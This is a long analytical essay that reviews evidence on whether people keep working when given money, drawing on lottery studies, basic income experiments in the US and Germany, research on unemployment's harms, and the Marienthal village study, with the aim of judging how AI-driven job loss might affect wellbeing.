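Between 85% and 89% of lottery winners in three studies kept working, according to *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by staff of the AI company Google DeepMind. One study, by Furåker and Hedenus, was in Sweden, and the other two, by Kaplan and by Arvey and colleagues, were in the United States. In 2026 dollars, the average prize was just under $400,000 in the Swedish study and $7.2 million in one of the American ones. Winners were more likely to keep working if their job was rewarding in itself or central to their identity.

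Chan and colleagues read this as a sign of how much people value work for reasons other than pay. That is plausible for the American winners, who could have lived on the money. It is less convincing for the Swedes, since few 40-year-olds can retire on $400,000.

The size of the prize also seems to matter. In the American study where the average prize was $7.2 million, the winners who kept working had won $5.2 million on average. If 85% to 89% of that sample kept working, the rest must have won an average of about $18 million to $23 million. A few very large jackpots could account for that gap, but it suggests that most of the people who quit had become extremely rich.

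The share of lottery winners who keep working is hard to interpret without a comparison group, because some people retire or lose their jobs every year without winning anything. People who buy many tickets also win more often and may differ from people who buy few. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) dealt with both problems in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* by using the random allocation of prizes among Swedish players.

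Cesarini and colleagues combined data from three sources: a type of savings account that paid prizes instead of interest, a subscription lottery that raises money for the Social Democratic Party, and a scratch card whose luckiest buyers draw their prize on a morning television show. They compared only players who had the same chance of each prize, so luck alone decided who got more. In the subscription lottery, for example, they matched each big winner with up to 100 players of the same age and sex who held the same number of tickets that month and did not win. Official records let them follow about 200,000 people, aged 21 to 64 when they won, with almost nobody dropping out. Most prizes were tiny, but nearly 1,500 were worth more than a million kronor, or about $140,000.

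Winners began earning less at once, and the effect lasted more than ten years. For each million kronor won, pre-tax earnings fell by about 11,000 kronor a year, or 5.5% of the average. The share of winners with a job fell by about 2 percentage points over the first five years, and working time fell by 1.3 hours a week, or 4%.

Most winners of a million kronor could not have stopped working for good. That sum was nearly six years of median disposable income in 2000, and the average winner was 48, with 16 years left until the usual Swedish retirement age of 65. But some scratch card winners drew a monthly income of 10,000 to 50,000 kronor for 10 to 50 years, and they responded much like winners of a lump sum with the same total value. At 2% interest, 20,000 kronor a month for 25 years is worth about as much as a lump sum of 4.7 million kronor, and it pays 40% more each year than the median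 disposable income in 2000. If the response grows in proportion to the prize, the average winner of that income would earn roughly a quarter less than before, and the share with a job would fall by about 9 percentage points. The true response may be smaller, because the estimates suggest that each extra krona has less effect in large prizes, although that difference could be chance.

Most people who could live modestly on their winnings would apparently go on working. Estimates of the effect vary. Golosov and colleagues (2023) found that American winners reduced their earnings more than Swedish winners did. An older American study by Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote found that people earn about 11 cents less for every extra dollar of unearned income, which would still leave most people at work.

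### Keeping a job and keeping full hours

A winner who goes from five days a week to two still counts among the 85% to 89% who kept working. The Swedish employment figure has the same weakness, because Cesarini and colleagues counted anyone who earned more than 25,000 kronor a year (about $3,500) as employed, which would include a nurse who worked only a few weeks each summer.

They estimate that people who stopped work altogether accounted for about 40% of the fall in earnings over the first five years, but only about 24% after ten years. Shorter hours explained most of the rest, and lower hourly pay explained a small part. Winners were no more likely than others to change employer, occupation or industry, so those who kept working seem to have stayed in the same job and worked less. Furåker and Hedenus similarly found that many of the winners they studied took unpaid leave for a few weeks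 at a time, and others reduced their hours.

This is closer to the future Keynes and Russell hoped for than to one without jobs. People who can afford more free time tend to cut their hours rather than quit. Some winners probably still worked more than they wished because their employers would not accept part-time hours.

Swedish winners of all ages cut their earnings by a similar amount in kronor. For each million kronor won, the cut was 8.9% of previous earnings for those aged 55 to 64, 5.9% for those under 35 and 4.4% for those in between. Kaplan found that older American winners were more likely to retire. In Sweden the effect on retirement was too small to distinguish from chance, which Cesarini and colleagues attribute to a pension system that steers most people to retire at 65. Younger winners give up more earnings over their lifetimes because they have more working years left. In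 the economists' model, someone who wins at 20 will earn 17 cents less after tax for every dollar won, and someone who wins at 60 will earn 4 cents less.

Winners' spouses also cut their earnings, by about half as much as the winners did. Looking only at winners therefore understates by about a fifth how much work households give up.

It is less clear whether the money makes winners happier. A 2020 paper by Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini, three of the four economists behind the Swedish study, found that winners had higher long-run life satisfaction but found no effect on mental health. This is according to Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, which reports a German cash experiment. Other lottery studies they cite found better mental health, or possibly worse, and one found no gain in life satisfaction. Since most winners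 go on working, the results mainly describe people who have both a job and more money, and are little evidence of how a rich person without a job would feel.

### Monthly payments

Lottery players may not be typical, and a lump sum is different from a regular income. Two recent experiments tested something closer to a basic income by choosing at random who would receive a monthly payment for three years. The non-profit research organisation OpenResearch ran the American one, described in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025). A German charity, Mein Grundeinkommen ("my basic income"), paid for the other. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the German experiment's effects on work, and Bohmann and colleagues report its effects on wellbeing.

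| | US trial | German pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $1,000 a month | €1,200 a month |
| Recipients | 1,000 | 107 |
| Comparison group | 2,000, who got $50 a month | 1,580, who got small fees for answering surveys |
| Who took part | Aged 21 to 40, on low incomes, in households of three on average | Aged 21 to 40, on below-average incomes, living alone |
| Share with a job | Fell by 3.9 points | No detectable change |
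| Hours worked | Fell by 1.4 a week | Fell by 1.3 a week |
| Freed time went to | Mainly leisure | Friends and sleep, and for some, training |
| Wellbeing | Higher in the first year only | Higher throughout, and 18 months afterwards |

The fall in hours was almost the same in the two countries, about a quarter of an hour per working day. The effects on employment may also be similar, even though the estimates differ. Bernhard and colleagues had only 107 recipients and can rule out only changes of more than 5 percentage points in either direction, so the German pilot could easily have missed a fall as large as the American one. The American estimate is also uncertain. Vivalt and colleagues found a fall of 2.2 points when they asked people whether they had a job and 6.6 points in state employment records, and they prefer a combination of the two. An earlier version of their paper gave 2.0 points,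 according to the abstract Marginal Revolution reprinted in July 2024.

The payments raised the Americans' household income by about 40% and the Germans' income by 46% to 110%. Even so, American recipients earned only about $1,800 a year less than the comparison group. Their partners cut their hours about as much as the recipients did, and the household's other income fell by about 29 cents for every dollar paid out.

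In the American trial, recipients kept time diaries on a phone app for one random weekday and one weekend day each month. They spent most of the freed time on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise, job hunting and self-improvement. Younger recipients may have studied more, but the evidence is weak. Recipients did not find better jobs, and although they were more interested in starting a business, they were no more likely to start one. These results may disappoint people who hoped free time would lead to study and enterprise, but leisure has value in itself.

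Each week, German recipients spent 1.3 more hours with friends and slept 1.2 to 2.5 hours longer. Together these increases exceed the time they saved from work, so the rest must have come from other activities or from time that had been idle. The share in training or education rose by about 3 percentage points.

### Did the money make people happier?

The two experiments differ most in their results for wellbeing. American recipients felt better than the comparison group in the first year, but not in the second or third. In the German pilot, an index that combines mental health, purpose in life and life satisfaction rose by 0.38 standard deviations, which in a typical distribution would move a person from the middle of the group to above about 65% of it. The gain held steady through the three years and was still 0.36 eighteen months after the payments stopped. Only satisfaction with income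 faded, and recipients became more satisfied with their work in the second half of the pilot.

Bohmann and colleagues think the German payments did more good because each recipient lived alone and controlled the whole sum, whereas an American recipient typically shared it with two others. They also point to Germany's near-universal health insurance and stronger safety net. The American participants were poorer, and money is usually assumed to matter more to the poor, so we would expect the American payments to have done more good. The fact that they did less gives the explanation some support.

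Recruitment may also have played a part. More than two million people applied to the German pilot after a public announcement that named the sum, so those who missed out knew how much they had missed. About half of those who took part supported a universal basic income. Most of the American participants joined after a letter that offered "$50 or more" a month, so their comparison group had less reason to be disappointed. Bohmann and colleagues consider disappointment and the wish to please researchers unlikely explanations, and neither would easily explain why the gain lasted so long after the payments ended. But part of the gap did come from the German comparison group, whose sense of purpose fell slightly, by about as much as the recipients' rose.

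Neither result is about life without a job. Almost all the German recipients worked for pay before the pilot, and most carried on. Bohmann and colleagues suggest that staying in work contributed to the gains in wellbeing. The closest thing to an experiment with people who had no job was Finland's, which compared a basic income with ordinary unemployment benefits. Bernhard and colleagues report that Verho and colleagues (2022) found no effect on employment. That trial tested whether people look for work less when they aren't required to, so it cannot show whether people with jobs would give them up.

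Results from smaller American pilots also suggest that modest payments do not lead large numbers of people to stop working. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, counts at least 122 such pilots between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 randomised trials with published results on employment, the share of recipients with a job rose by 0.8 percentage points on average. But the pilots paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people, or roughly $12,000 each in total. That is a third of what OpenResearch paid each recipient, and too little for anyone to give up work for long.

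### What people say they would do

No experiment has offered a random group of workers their whole salary for life, but researchers can ask workers what they would do if they received this. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Jacobs works at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, which supported the survey, and the polling organisation More in Common ran it.

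Workers said whether they would leave their job for a guaranteed income at various percentages of their salary, in steps of 10 points up to 120%. Most would leave for an income equal to their salary, but 20% would stay even at 120%. This share was similar among low earners (21%), middle earners (18%) and high earners (22%). It was 21% among white-collar workers and 17% among blue-collar workers.

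Jacobs also sorted workers by what they said they valued most in their job, which only weakly predicted how much money they would want before leaving it. Just over a quarter cared mainly about pay, a third cared most about the work itself, and the rest cared most about company or status. The typical worker who valued the work itself wanted 80% of salary before leaving, against 70% for the typical worker who cared mainly about pay. After adjustment for income, occupation and country, the average difference was about 2 percentage points, or 5 to 6 counting those who refused every offer.

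Much of the difference between these answers and the lottery studies, in which few people quit, comes from what people would have to give up. Jacobs describes the income as a replacement for the wage, so a worker earning $50,000 would choose between $50,000 with a job and $50,000 without one. A lottery winner with the same salary and a prize of $50,000 a year would have $100,000 by staying and $50,000 by leaving. In the previous section's model, Ruth would leave her job for about 67% of her pay if she had no other income, but she would keep working if she received $50,000 a year on top of her pay.

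With AI, people could receive a basic income on top of any wages, as they would a prize, or they could lose their jobs and receive only the replacement income. The one worker in five who would refuse 120% of salary to stop working would presumably feel worse off even if the replacement were that high. Jacobs concludes that a basic income might be necessary and still fail to make up for what people lose.

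One comparison suggests that people greatly overstate how much less they would work if they had more money. Kimball and Shapiro (2008) asked people about imaginary lottery winnings, and the answers implied that they would give up 37 cents of lifetime earnings for every dollar won. Cesarini and colleagues, who cite that figure, estimate that actual Swedish winners gave up about 8 cents on average. The studies differ in country and method, which may explain some of the gap. But it is also easier to say you would quit than to tell your boss, leave your colleagues and find other ways to spend your time.

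The errors could also go the other way. Some people may say they would never leave their jobs because it sounds better, but might accept the money if it arrived. Those who say they would leave are guessing how they would feel after a year at home, and few have tried it. Korinek and Juelfs worry about people guessing wrong, and a survey of people with jobs cannot show whether they have.

### Small sums, short periods and working neighbours

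The American payments came to $36,000 over three years, a little more than one year of the average household's earlier income. The German ones came to €43,200, or about 22 months of the average recipient's net pay. Someone who quit a job at 30 to live on either set of payments would need another at 33, and might have to explain the three-year gap to employers. OpenResearch reminded recipients of the end date several times in the final year. A lifelong income might lead many more people to quit.

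How much more people would cut back on work if the payments were permanent depends partly on whether they plan ahead. Someone who spreads $36,000 over the 35 years left until retirement has only about $1,000 more a year to live on, and so has little reason to work less. But the American recipients saved little or nothing overall, using nearly all the money as it came to buy things or take time off. They may therefore have responded more as they would to a permanent $1,000 a month than the three-year limit suggests. The Germans saved about a third of their payments, so the limit may have affected them more.

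Alaska has the closest thing to a permanent payment for everyone. Each year the state pays residents part of the earnings of its oil fund. Bernhard and colleagues report that Jones and Marinescu found this dividend had no effect on employment but raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. The 2019 dividend was $1,606, or about $31 a week, which is too little to retire on.

In the lotteries and the two large experiments, nearly everyone the recipients knew still had to work. More people might choose to stop if their friends and neighbours had stopped too. But employers competing with a generous basic income might improve pay or conditions to keep their staff, which would draw some people back to work. The German pilot paid 107 people in a country of more than 80 million, so it could not have changed what any employer offers, and Bernhard and colleagues say the effects of a larger scheme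 are harder to predict.

Nearly all these studies also concern people who could keep working or find work. A Swedish winner who spent a dull year at home could look for another job, and jobs were still available. Workers replaced by AI might have the same income without that option, and in that respect they would be more like unemployed people today.

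## How much of the harm of unemployment is lost income?

Unlike lottery winners, unemployed people lose their pay and their job together, so their unhappiness could come from either loss. A generous basic income would replace only the pay. Economists who try to separate the two effects usually find that lost income accounts for the smaller part of the harm, though its share depends on the method. The harm also looks very different when researchers measure daily mood.

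### How much unhappier are unemployed people?

*The relationship between unemployment and wellbeing* (Gedikli, Miraglia and colleagues, 2022) combined 46 samples from studies that surveyed people repeatedly in rich countries. On average, unemployed people's wellbeing was 0.32 standard deviations lower than that of people with jobs. In a normal distribution, this puts the average unemployed person below about 63% of employed people. The gap was 0.25 for life satisfaction and 0.22 for mental health. For people who had been out of work for more than a year or two, it was 0.76, or 0.53 without the least direct estimates. In the studies that reported men and women separately, men suffered more.

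Some of this gap may exist before people lose their jobs. Gedikli and colleagues found that poor wellbeing predicted later unemployment slightly better than unemployment predicted later poor wellbeing, though only a handful of studies allowed that comparison.

*Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (Winkelmann and Winkelmann, 1998) followed West German men through annual interviews between 1984 and 1989 and compared each man's ratings of his life across years. In 1984, employed men rated their lives at 7.6 out of 10 on average and unemployed men at 5.6. Men who had a job in 1984 but were unemployed in another survey year averaged 7.3, so only about 0.3 points of the two-point gap existed while they were working. Men's ratings fell by 1.19 points when they went from a job to unemployment, and unemployed men's ratings rose by 1.12 when they found a job. Men who were still unemployed a year later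 had not recovered.

### When the whole workplace closes

A man could still lose his job because his life was already going wrong, for instance if he had started to drink. This is much less likely when his whole workplace closes, because good and bad workers lose their jobs together. Several countries have records that link closures to deaths.

*Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation* (Browning and Heinesen, 2011) studied about 33,000 Danish men whose private-sector workplaces closed between 1986 and 2002. All had worked full-time and had little or no recent unemployment. The study compared them with a group from workplaces that were not shrinking, weighted to resemble them. The men whose workplaces closed were 84% more likely to die than the comparison group in the year of the closure, 36% more likely over the next four years, 17% over ten years and 10%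 over twenty.

Deaths from heart and circulatory disease rose, as did suicide attempts, traffic accidents and illness caused by alcohol. Deaths from cancer did not rise, as they probably would have if the closing firms had simply employed sicker men. The effect on deaths was larger where unemployment was high, perhaps because it took longer to find another job there.

Results from the United States are similar. In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Sullivan and von Wachter found that death rates among long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania were 50% to 100% higher than expected in the year after they lost their jobs. Twenty years later the men's annual risk of death was still 10% to 15% higher. If this higher risk lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would die 1.0 to 1.5 years earlier.

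Job loss raises the risk of death by a large proportion, but the underlying risk is small. *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality*, a Dutch study of older men, found that a firm's closure raised the chance of dying within five years by 0.6 percentage points, or about one extra death per 170 men. VATT, the Finnish Institute for Economic Research, reports 27 extra deaths per 10,000 displaced men over five years, or about one per 370.

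Researchers disagree about how long the damage lasts. *Does Job Loss Shorten Life?* (2009), Eliason and Storrie's study of all the Swedish workplaces that closed in 1987 and 1988, found that men's deaths rose by 44% in the first four years. According to Browning and Heinesen, it found no effect after that. The Danish figures, an increase of 17% over ten years and 10% over twenty, lie between the Swedish and American ones and imply an increase below 10% in the second decade. Browning and Heinesen still think job loss did more than hasten deaths that were only a few years away, because otherwise the total would have evened out within twenty years. The Finnish researchers found higher mortality throughout the twenty years they studied, among the men's partners too.

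Some studies find less harm to health. *Job displacement and stress-related health outcomes* (Browning, Dano and Heinesen, 2006), an earlier Danish study, found that job loss did not increase hospital admissions for stress-related illness. It used a smaller dataset and included workers with weaker ties to the labour market. *Unemployment and Health* (Picchio and Ubaldi, 2023) examined 327 results from 65 articles and found that unemployment harms health, but that the average effect is quite small. It also found signs that journals favour striking results from two of the methods economists use to establish causes, so the true effects may be smaller than the published ones.

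People's mental health seems to improve when they find work. *Mental health effects of unemployment and re-employment*, a review of studies that followed people over time, found that symptoms fell by about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations after re-employment, though the certainty of the evidence was low. Income may take longer to recover. VATT reports that displaced Finnish workers never caught up with the comparison group's earnings, even if they found new jobs. Some of the lasting harm to health could therefore come from lower pay, and deaths after closures are not enough to show how much of the harm is financial.

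### Splitting the loss into money and the rest

Winkelmann and Winkelmann tried to separate the harm of lost income from the other harms of unemployment. They estimated how unemployment changes a man's chance of rating his life above 7 when his household income stays the same, and how income changes that chance when his job status stays the same. The first effect is the non-financial harm of unemployment. The second, multiplied by the income he loses, is the financial harm.

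In the units of their model, the harm of unemployment apart from lost income was 0.96. Income had an effect of 0.13, and they assumed that an unemployed man's income fell by half. They therefore put the harm from lost income at 0.13 × 0.5, or about 0.07, which means 94% of the harm has nothing to do with current income. But their model uses the logarithm of income, which falls by 0.69 when income halves, so the harm from lost income should be about 0.09 and the remaining share 91%. Other versions of their model imply shares of about 84% to 89%. An earlier version of the paper, *Unemployment: Where Does It Hurt?*, gave 85% to 93%.

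The method probably understates the importance of money, because surveys measure income with errors that make its effect look smaller than it is. The problem is worse when researchers compare a man with himself a year earlier, since much of the change in his reported income may be noise. When Winkelmann and Winkelmann compared different men instead, the estimated effect of income rose from 0.13 to 0.23, although that could also be because cheerful men earn more.

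Controlling for a person's current income does not control for their financial prospects. Someone who can still pay the rent may worry about running out of savings or having to take a worse-paid job. This method counts that worry as a non-financial harm, although money would relieve it. It also lumps together everything that income does not explain, so it cannot show whether the person misses their colleagues, routine or status.

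Gedikli and colleagues report that many other studies also find that unemployment lowers wellbeing after adjusting for income, so the general finding does not depend on one German survey. Most of the fall in life satisfaction seems to be due to something other than the immediate loss of income, but we can't be confident that this share is 91% rather than, say, 70%.

### Do educated people and people who quit suffer as much?

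Said relies on Winkelmann and Winkelmann and reports their main result correctly. But he also writes that men whose household income fell a lot suffered only slightly more than men whose income fell little, and the study did not sort men by how much income they lost. It also did not measure idleness or sense of purpose, which he names as the main causes of the harm.

His claim about people who stop work by choice is weaker. He says their life satisfaction falls 64% as much as that of people who lose their jobs, based on a fall of 0.89 points among 113 men and 1.40 points among 161 men. Winkelmann and Winkelmann counted a man's exit as involuntary if he left because of trouble with a supervisor, cutbacks or bankruptcy, and otherwise as voluntary. But the men in both groups had then registered as unemployed. The "voluntary" group would include a man who resigned expecting to find a better job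 and failed to, so it is weak evidence about people who wanted a life of leisure. The difference between the groups is also small enough to be due to chance.

Men who left the labour force are a better comparison. Their life satisfaction fell by 0.40 points, a third as much as that of men who became unemployed. Men aged 50 and over who were out of the labour force seemed no less satisfied than if they had been working. Winkelmann and Winkelmann attribute this to early retirement. But for men aged 30 to 49, being out of the labour force did about three-quarters as much harm as unemployment. That gives Said some support, although illness kept some of these men from working and the model adjusts for health only crudely.

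Said's claim that unemployment is harder on educated people comes from Clark and Oswald's British data, which Oswald (1997) summarises in *The Missing Piece of the Unemployment Puzzle*. On a questionnaire that scores mental distress from 0 to 12, the 522 unemployed people averaged 2.98 and the 4,893 employees 1.45. Highly educated unemployed people had the highest average, 3.44, while people with few or no qualifications averaged 2.70 without a job and 1.43 with one.

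These figures support Said's claim about who was most distressed, though they imply a rise of 89% for the least qualified, not the 77% he gives. But they include only 86 highly educated unemployed people, all surveyed in a single year. Said says Winkelmann and Winkelmann showed that the effect is almost entirely causal, but their models do not include education. Gedikli and colleagues found no significant difference by education, though only 11 to 15 samples had data on it. Education is also an imperfect sign of the savings Said has in mind, since a lawyer with a large mortgage may have more to fear from losing a salary than a cleaner who rents.

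### Do benefits soften the harm?

If lost income did much of the damage, unemployed people should be less unhappy where benefits are generous. Chan and colleagues conclude from their review that social safety nets strongly affect how severe the harm is. Gedikli and colleagues describe an older analysis by Paul and Moser, in which unemployment harmed mental health more in countries with lower national income and greater inequality. Both results suggest that money matters, but rich and equal countries differ from others in many ways besides their benefits.

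*Psychological and physical well-being during unemployment*, a 2005 meta-analysis by McKee-Ryan and colleagues, found that the size of unemployment benefits did not change the relationship between unemployment and mental health. But unemployed people with more resources for coping, including financial ones, had better mental health. Perhaps having enough to live on without fear protects people, and that depends on savings, debts and a partner's earnings as well as benefits.

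Winkelmann and Winkelmann's *Happiness and Unemployment* (1995) concluded that income support does very little to reduce the unhappiness of the unemployed. This conclusion follows from their small estimate for income, so it has the same weaknesses as that estimate. The deaths after closures support the conclusion, however. Denmark, Sweden and Finland all have more generous welfare states than Pennsylvania did in the 1980s, and their benefits may have prevented much poverty, yet job loss still raised men's mortality in all three countries. In the first year, the Danish increase was as large as the American one.

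Unemployment benefits usually end, and recipients generally have to prove that they are looking for work. A basic income would have no end date or job-search requirement, which could matter, but nobody has tested whether a secure income for life would protect people who lose their jobs.

### Unhappy lives and pleasant days

Unemployed people's days may be better than their view of their lives suggests. For *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day* (2009), Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues interviewed 366 full-time workers and 348 long-term unemployed people in Berlin and the Magdeburg region. Each person divided the previous day into episodes, such as breakfast or the journey to work. For each episode, they rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they had felt four positive emotions, such as happiness, and four negative ones, such as stress. The researchers scored each episode's mood as the average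 positive rating minus the average negative one, and weighted each score by the episode's length.

The employed rated their lives at 7.1 out of 10 and the unemployed at 4.6. But the average mood score for the day was 4.23 for the employed and 4.24 for the unemployed.

Two opposite effects on average mood cancelled out. The unemployed felt worse during almost every activity. While eating, for example, they scored 5.0 and the employed 6.2. Knabe and colleagues call this the saddening effect. If workers had kept their own timetable but felt as the unemployed did during each activity, their average would have been 0.45 lower. But the employed spent much of the day at work, which had their lowest score of any activity, 2.7, while the unemployed spent those hours mostly on things people enjoy more. This raised the unemployed average by 0.46. On Sundays, when most workers were also free, the employed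 were in a better mood than the unemployed.

The worst part of an unemployed person's day was looking for work, which scored 0.8. About a quarter of the unemployed people in the study had done so the day before, for over two hours on average. People with a secure income who had stopped looking would be spared this, so their days might be better than those of the unemployed people in the study.

Krueger and Mueller (2008) had reached a gloomier result by a similar method. They found that unemployed people felt more sadness, stress and pain than employed people did during similar activities, especially when watching television or looking for a job. Knabe and colleagues found the same gap, but argue that comparing similar activities leaves out the hours the employed spend at work, which they don't enjoy much. The whole day seems the better measure of whether unemployment makes people's days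 worse.

In *Time use, unemployment, and well-being*, Hoang and Knabe (2021) repeated the comparison with nationally representative British diaries from 2014 and 2015. The unemployed were again much less satisfied with their lives than the employed and enjoyed most activities less, but the employed ranked work among their least enjoyable activities. A summary of this research for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology concludes that most unemployed people seem able to enjoy their days but suffer when they reflect on their lives.

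The British result partly makes up for weaknesses in the German one. Only about 15% of the unemployed people approached for the German study took part, and they may have been more cheerful than those who refused. The employed and unemployed groups also differed in more than whether they had jobs. The employed were on average six years older, were four times as likely to have a degree, and had more than three times the household income. The interviewers spoke to each person only once, so the study cannot show how people's days changed after they lost a job.

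A good average day also doesn't mean good mental health, because the average can hide an hour of despair among many small pleasures. Clark and Oswald's results come from a questionnaire that covers, among other things, whether people have been able to enjoy their day-to-day activities and whether they have felt unhappy and depressed. Unemployed people scored twice as high on distress as people with jobs. Gedikli and colleagues found nearly as large a gap in mental health as in life satisfaction.

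### Could wealth make up for a lost job?

Suppose life satisfaction rises by β for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of income, and losing a job lowers satisfaction by D when income stays the same. To be as satisfied as before, a person who lost their job would need e^(D/β) times their old income. Winkelmann and Winkelmann's estimates give the following multiples.

| Whom and what they compared | D | β | Income must multiply by | Needed by a household that had $50,000 |
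|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same men over time, 1984–89 | 0.958 | 0.130 | 1,586 | $79 million a year |
| Same men over time, 1984–86 | 0.900 | 0.165 | 234 | $11.7 million a year |
| Different men | 0.892 | 0.230 | 48 | $2.4 million a year |
| Same men, chance of a rating of 5 or more | 1.174 | 0.320 | 39 | $2.0 million a year |

Winkelmann and Winkelmann gave a much lower figure, saying that income would have to rise by "roughly 7" times its original level. They counted each extra 100% of the old income as equally valuable, whereas a logarithm counts each doubling as equally valuable, and each doubling takes twice as much extra income as the one before.

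None of these multiples is a believable estimate of how much extra income would make up for not having a job. The estimate of β in the first row is so uncertain that the true multiple could plausibly be as low as 54 or as high as a 21-digit number. Nobody in the survey became 39 times richer, let alone 1,586 times, so the formula extrapolates far beyond the incomes in the data. D may also be smaller for rich people, who can afford to replace some of what a job gave them.

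The results also conflict with how people behave. In Ruth and Omar's model, someone who needed 39 times their old income to make up for a lost job would pay 97% of their income to keep working. But people retire every day, and most of the workers in Jacobs's survey said they would leave their job for an income equal to their salary. D probably measures the misery of wanting a job and failing to get one, which a person who is glad to stop working would not feel.

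A different estimate of β implies that far less money would make up for unemployment. In the German basic income pilot, payments that raised people's incomes by 46% to 110% improved an index of wellbeing by 0.38 standard deviations, which implies a β of roughly 0.5 to 1.0. If unemployment lowers wellbeing by 0.32, as Gedikli and colleagues found, an unemployed person would need about 1.4 to 1.9 times what they now live on. The long-term unemployed, whose loss is 0.76, would need about 2.1 to 4.4 times. This calculation combines two different measures of wellbeing and assumes that money would help people without jobs as much as it helped the pilot's participants, most of whom had jobs. In the American trial, wellbeing gains disappeared after a year, which suggests that almost no sum would be enough. The estimates therefore range from less than double what an unemployed person now lives on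 to more money than anyone has, and the data cannot narrow that range much.

Barnett and colleagues call a tenfold rise in output conservative. If everyone's income also rose tenfold, the estimates in the table imply that the money would make up for between 31% and 63% of the harm of unemployment.

Data from many countries suggest that more money would help. Betsey Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, shows that life satisfaction rises steadily with the logarithm of national income per person, with a correlation of about 0.8. Within each of the 25 largest countries, the same percentage rise in income also goes with a similar rise in wellbeing, and she finds no income at which the gains clearly stop. But she warns that growth raises wellbeing only if other things stay equal. Since the early 1990s, the share of Americans who call themselves "very happy" has fallen even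 as the country has grown richer, which she links partly to loneliness and partly to how unequally the gains were shared. Most people in the rich countries she studies have jobs or live among people who do, so the pattern may not hold for a rich country without work.

Sense of purpose follows a different pattern. When Gallup asked people in 132 countries whether their lives had an important purpose or meaning, those in poor countries were more likely to say yes. The psychologists Oishi and Diener, whom Stevenson cites, found that the difference disappears after adjusting for how religious people are, so wealth itself may not reduce purpose, though it doesn't seem to add much either. National income also has little connection with whether people did something interesting the day before or felt proud of something they did. In a Japanese government survey, richer people reported slightly more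 *ikigai*, a word for what makes life worth living, but volunteering and taking part in community life mattered much more.

If income adds nothing to a person's sense of purpose, β is zero and no multiple of income will make up for a loss of purpose. The studies that Gedikli and colleagues combined cannot show whether unemployment reduces people's sense of purpose, because none of them measured it.

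## What does a job give people besides money?

Economists find that lost income explains only part of the harm of unemployment. A large part remains, and their method cannot show what it consists of. In a US poll that Chan and colleagues cite, 67% said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Psychologists have tried to be more specific, and many start from a study of an Austrian village where the loss of one employer affected nearly every family.

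### The village that lost its factory

The village of Marienthal, about twenty miles from Vienna, grew up around a textile factory founded in the 1830s. The factory shut down in stages between July 1929 and February 1930, and demolition began a few days after the last machines stopped. By January 1932, only 93 of the village's 478 families had a member with a job. Three-quarters of the families lived on unemployment payments, and incomes averaged about a quarter of normal wages.

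A team of psychologists from Vienna studied the village that winter and spring, and Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel published the results in *Marienthal* (1933). They thought official statistics revealed too little about how unemployed people lived and journalists focused on unusual cases, so they combined counting with close contact with the villagers. They opened a file on every family, recorded the life stories of 32 men and 30 women, and asked 80 people to write down how they had spent one day. They also collected figures on library loans, club membership and shop sales, and 40 families noted what they ate for a week.

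Everyone on the team had to be useful to the village. They handed out about 200 pieces of used clothing, brought in two doctors to see patients for free on Saturdays, and ran a pattern design course that about fifty women attended. The researchers got into about a hundred homes by asking people which clothes they needed.

Many of the researchers were socialists committed to meaningful work, according to the history site Migrant Knowledge (2020), so they may have been quick to see harm in idleness. Clavey (2019), in *Resiliency or Resignation*, notes that admirers of the study have largely overlooked its political origins. But the researchers' politics would have led them to expect rebellion, as Marxists at the time did from mass unemployment, and they found people who had mostly given up.

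### Days without hours

People with so much free time might have been expected to read more. Instead, loans from the workers' library fell by 49% between 1929 and 1931, although the library had abolished its borrowing fee and taken over the books of another library nearby. The average reader borrowed 3.23 books in 1929 and 1.60 in 1931. (The book attributes the fall mainly to a loss of readers, but these figures imply that the number of readers hardly changed, so one of them is probably wrong.)

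Political and club life shrank as well. Between 1927 and 1930, subscriptions fell by 60% for the Social Democrats' serious newspaper and by only 27% for the party's lighter one, even though the serious paper cost the unemployed less than half as much. Between 1927 and 1931 the party lost a third of its members, the athletic club about half and the choral society 62%, although all three had cut their fees to a token amount. Some of the choral society's loss was office staff who moved away. The organisations that kept or gained members offered something of practical value. The cycling club, which helped its members with insurance, stayed the same size, and the cremation society grew by 19%.

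Some activities recovered. The theatre club put on four productions in 1929, when people were panicking, and ten in 1930. The wrestling and football clubs closed but reopened a year later. So some of the paralysis was shock that wore off, although the library figures kept falling.

The most famous findings concern time. Most men had stopped carrying a watch. The researchers watched from a hidden window as a hundred people walked along the main street around noon. Of the 68 men, 46 stopped at least twice and only 6 did not stop. Of the 32 women, 5 stopped at least twice and 12 did not stop. The researchers also timed fifty people who covered a reasonable distance without stopping. The men averaged about 2.3 miles an hour and the women about 2.7.

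In their timetables, the men often put down a whole hour for an activity that could only have taken five minutes. One unemployed man, aged 33, got up between six and seven, woke his sons for school, fetched wood and water, and went out to the field to avoid his wife's question about what to cook. Then he wrote, "In the meantime midday comes around." In the afternoon he spent an hour at a shop three minutes from his home. For comparison, the researchers printed the timetable of a metalworker in Vienna who still had his job. After an eight-hour shift, he talked to his wife, fetched the children from the playground and went to a party meeting. He was awake for 17 hours, compared with 13½ for the unemployed man.

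The researchers classified each man's morning and afternoon by his main activity. The men spent 35% of mornings and 41% of afternoons sitting at home, going for a walk or standing about in the street. They spent another 14% of mornings and 16% of afternoons at the workmen's club, playing cards or chatting, and only 12% and 15% on substantial household work such as chopping wood or tending the vegetable plot.

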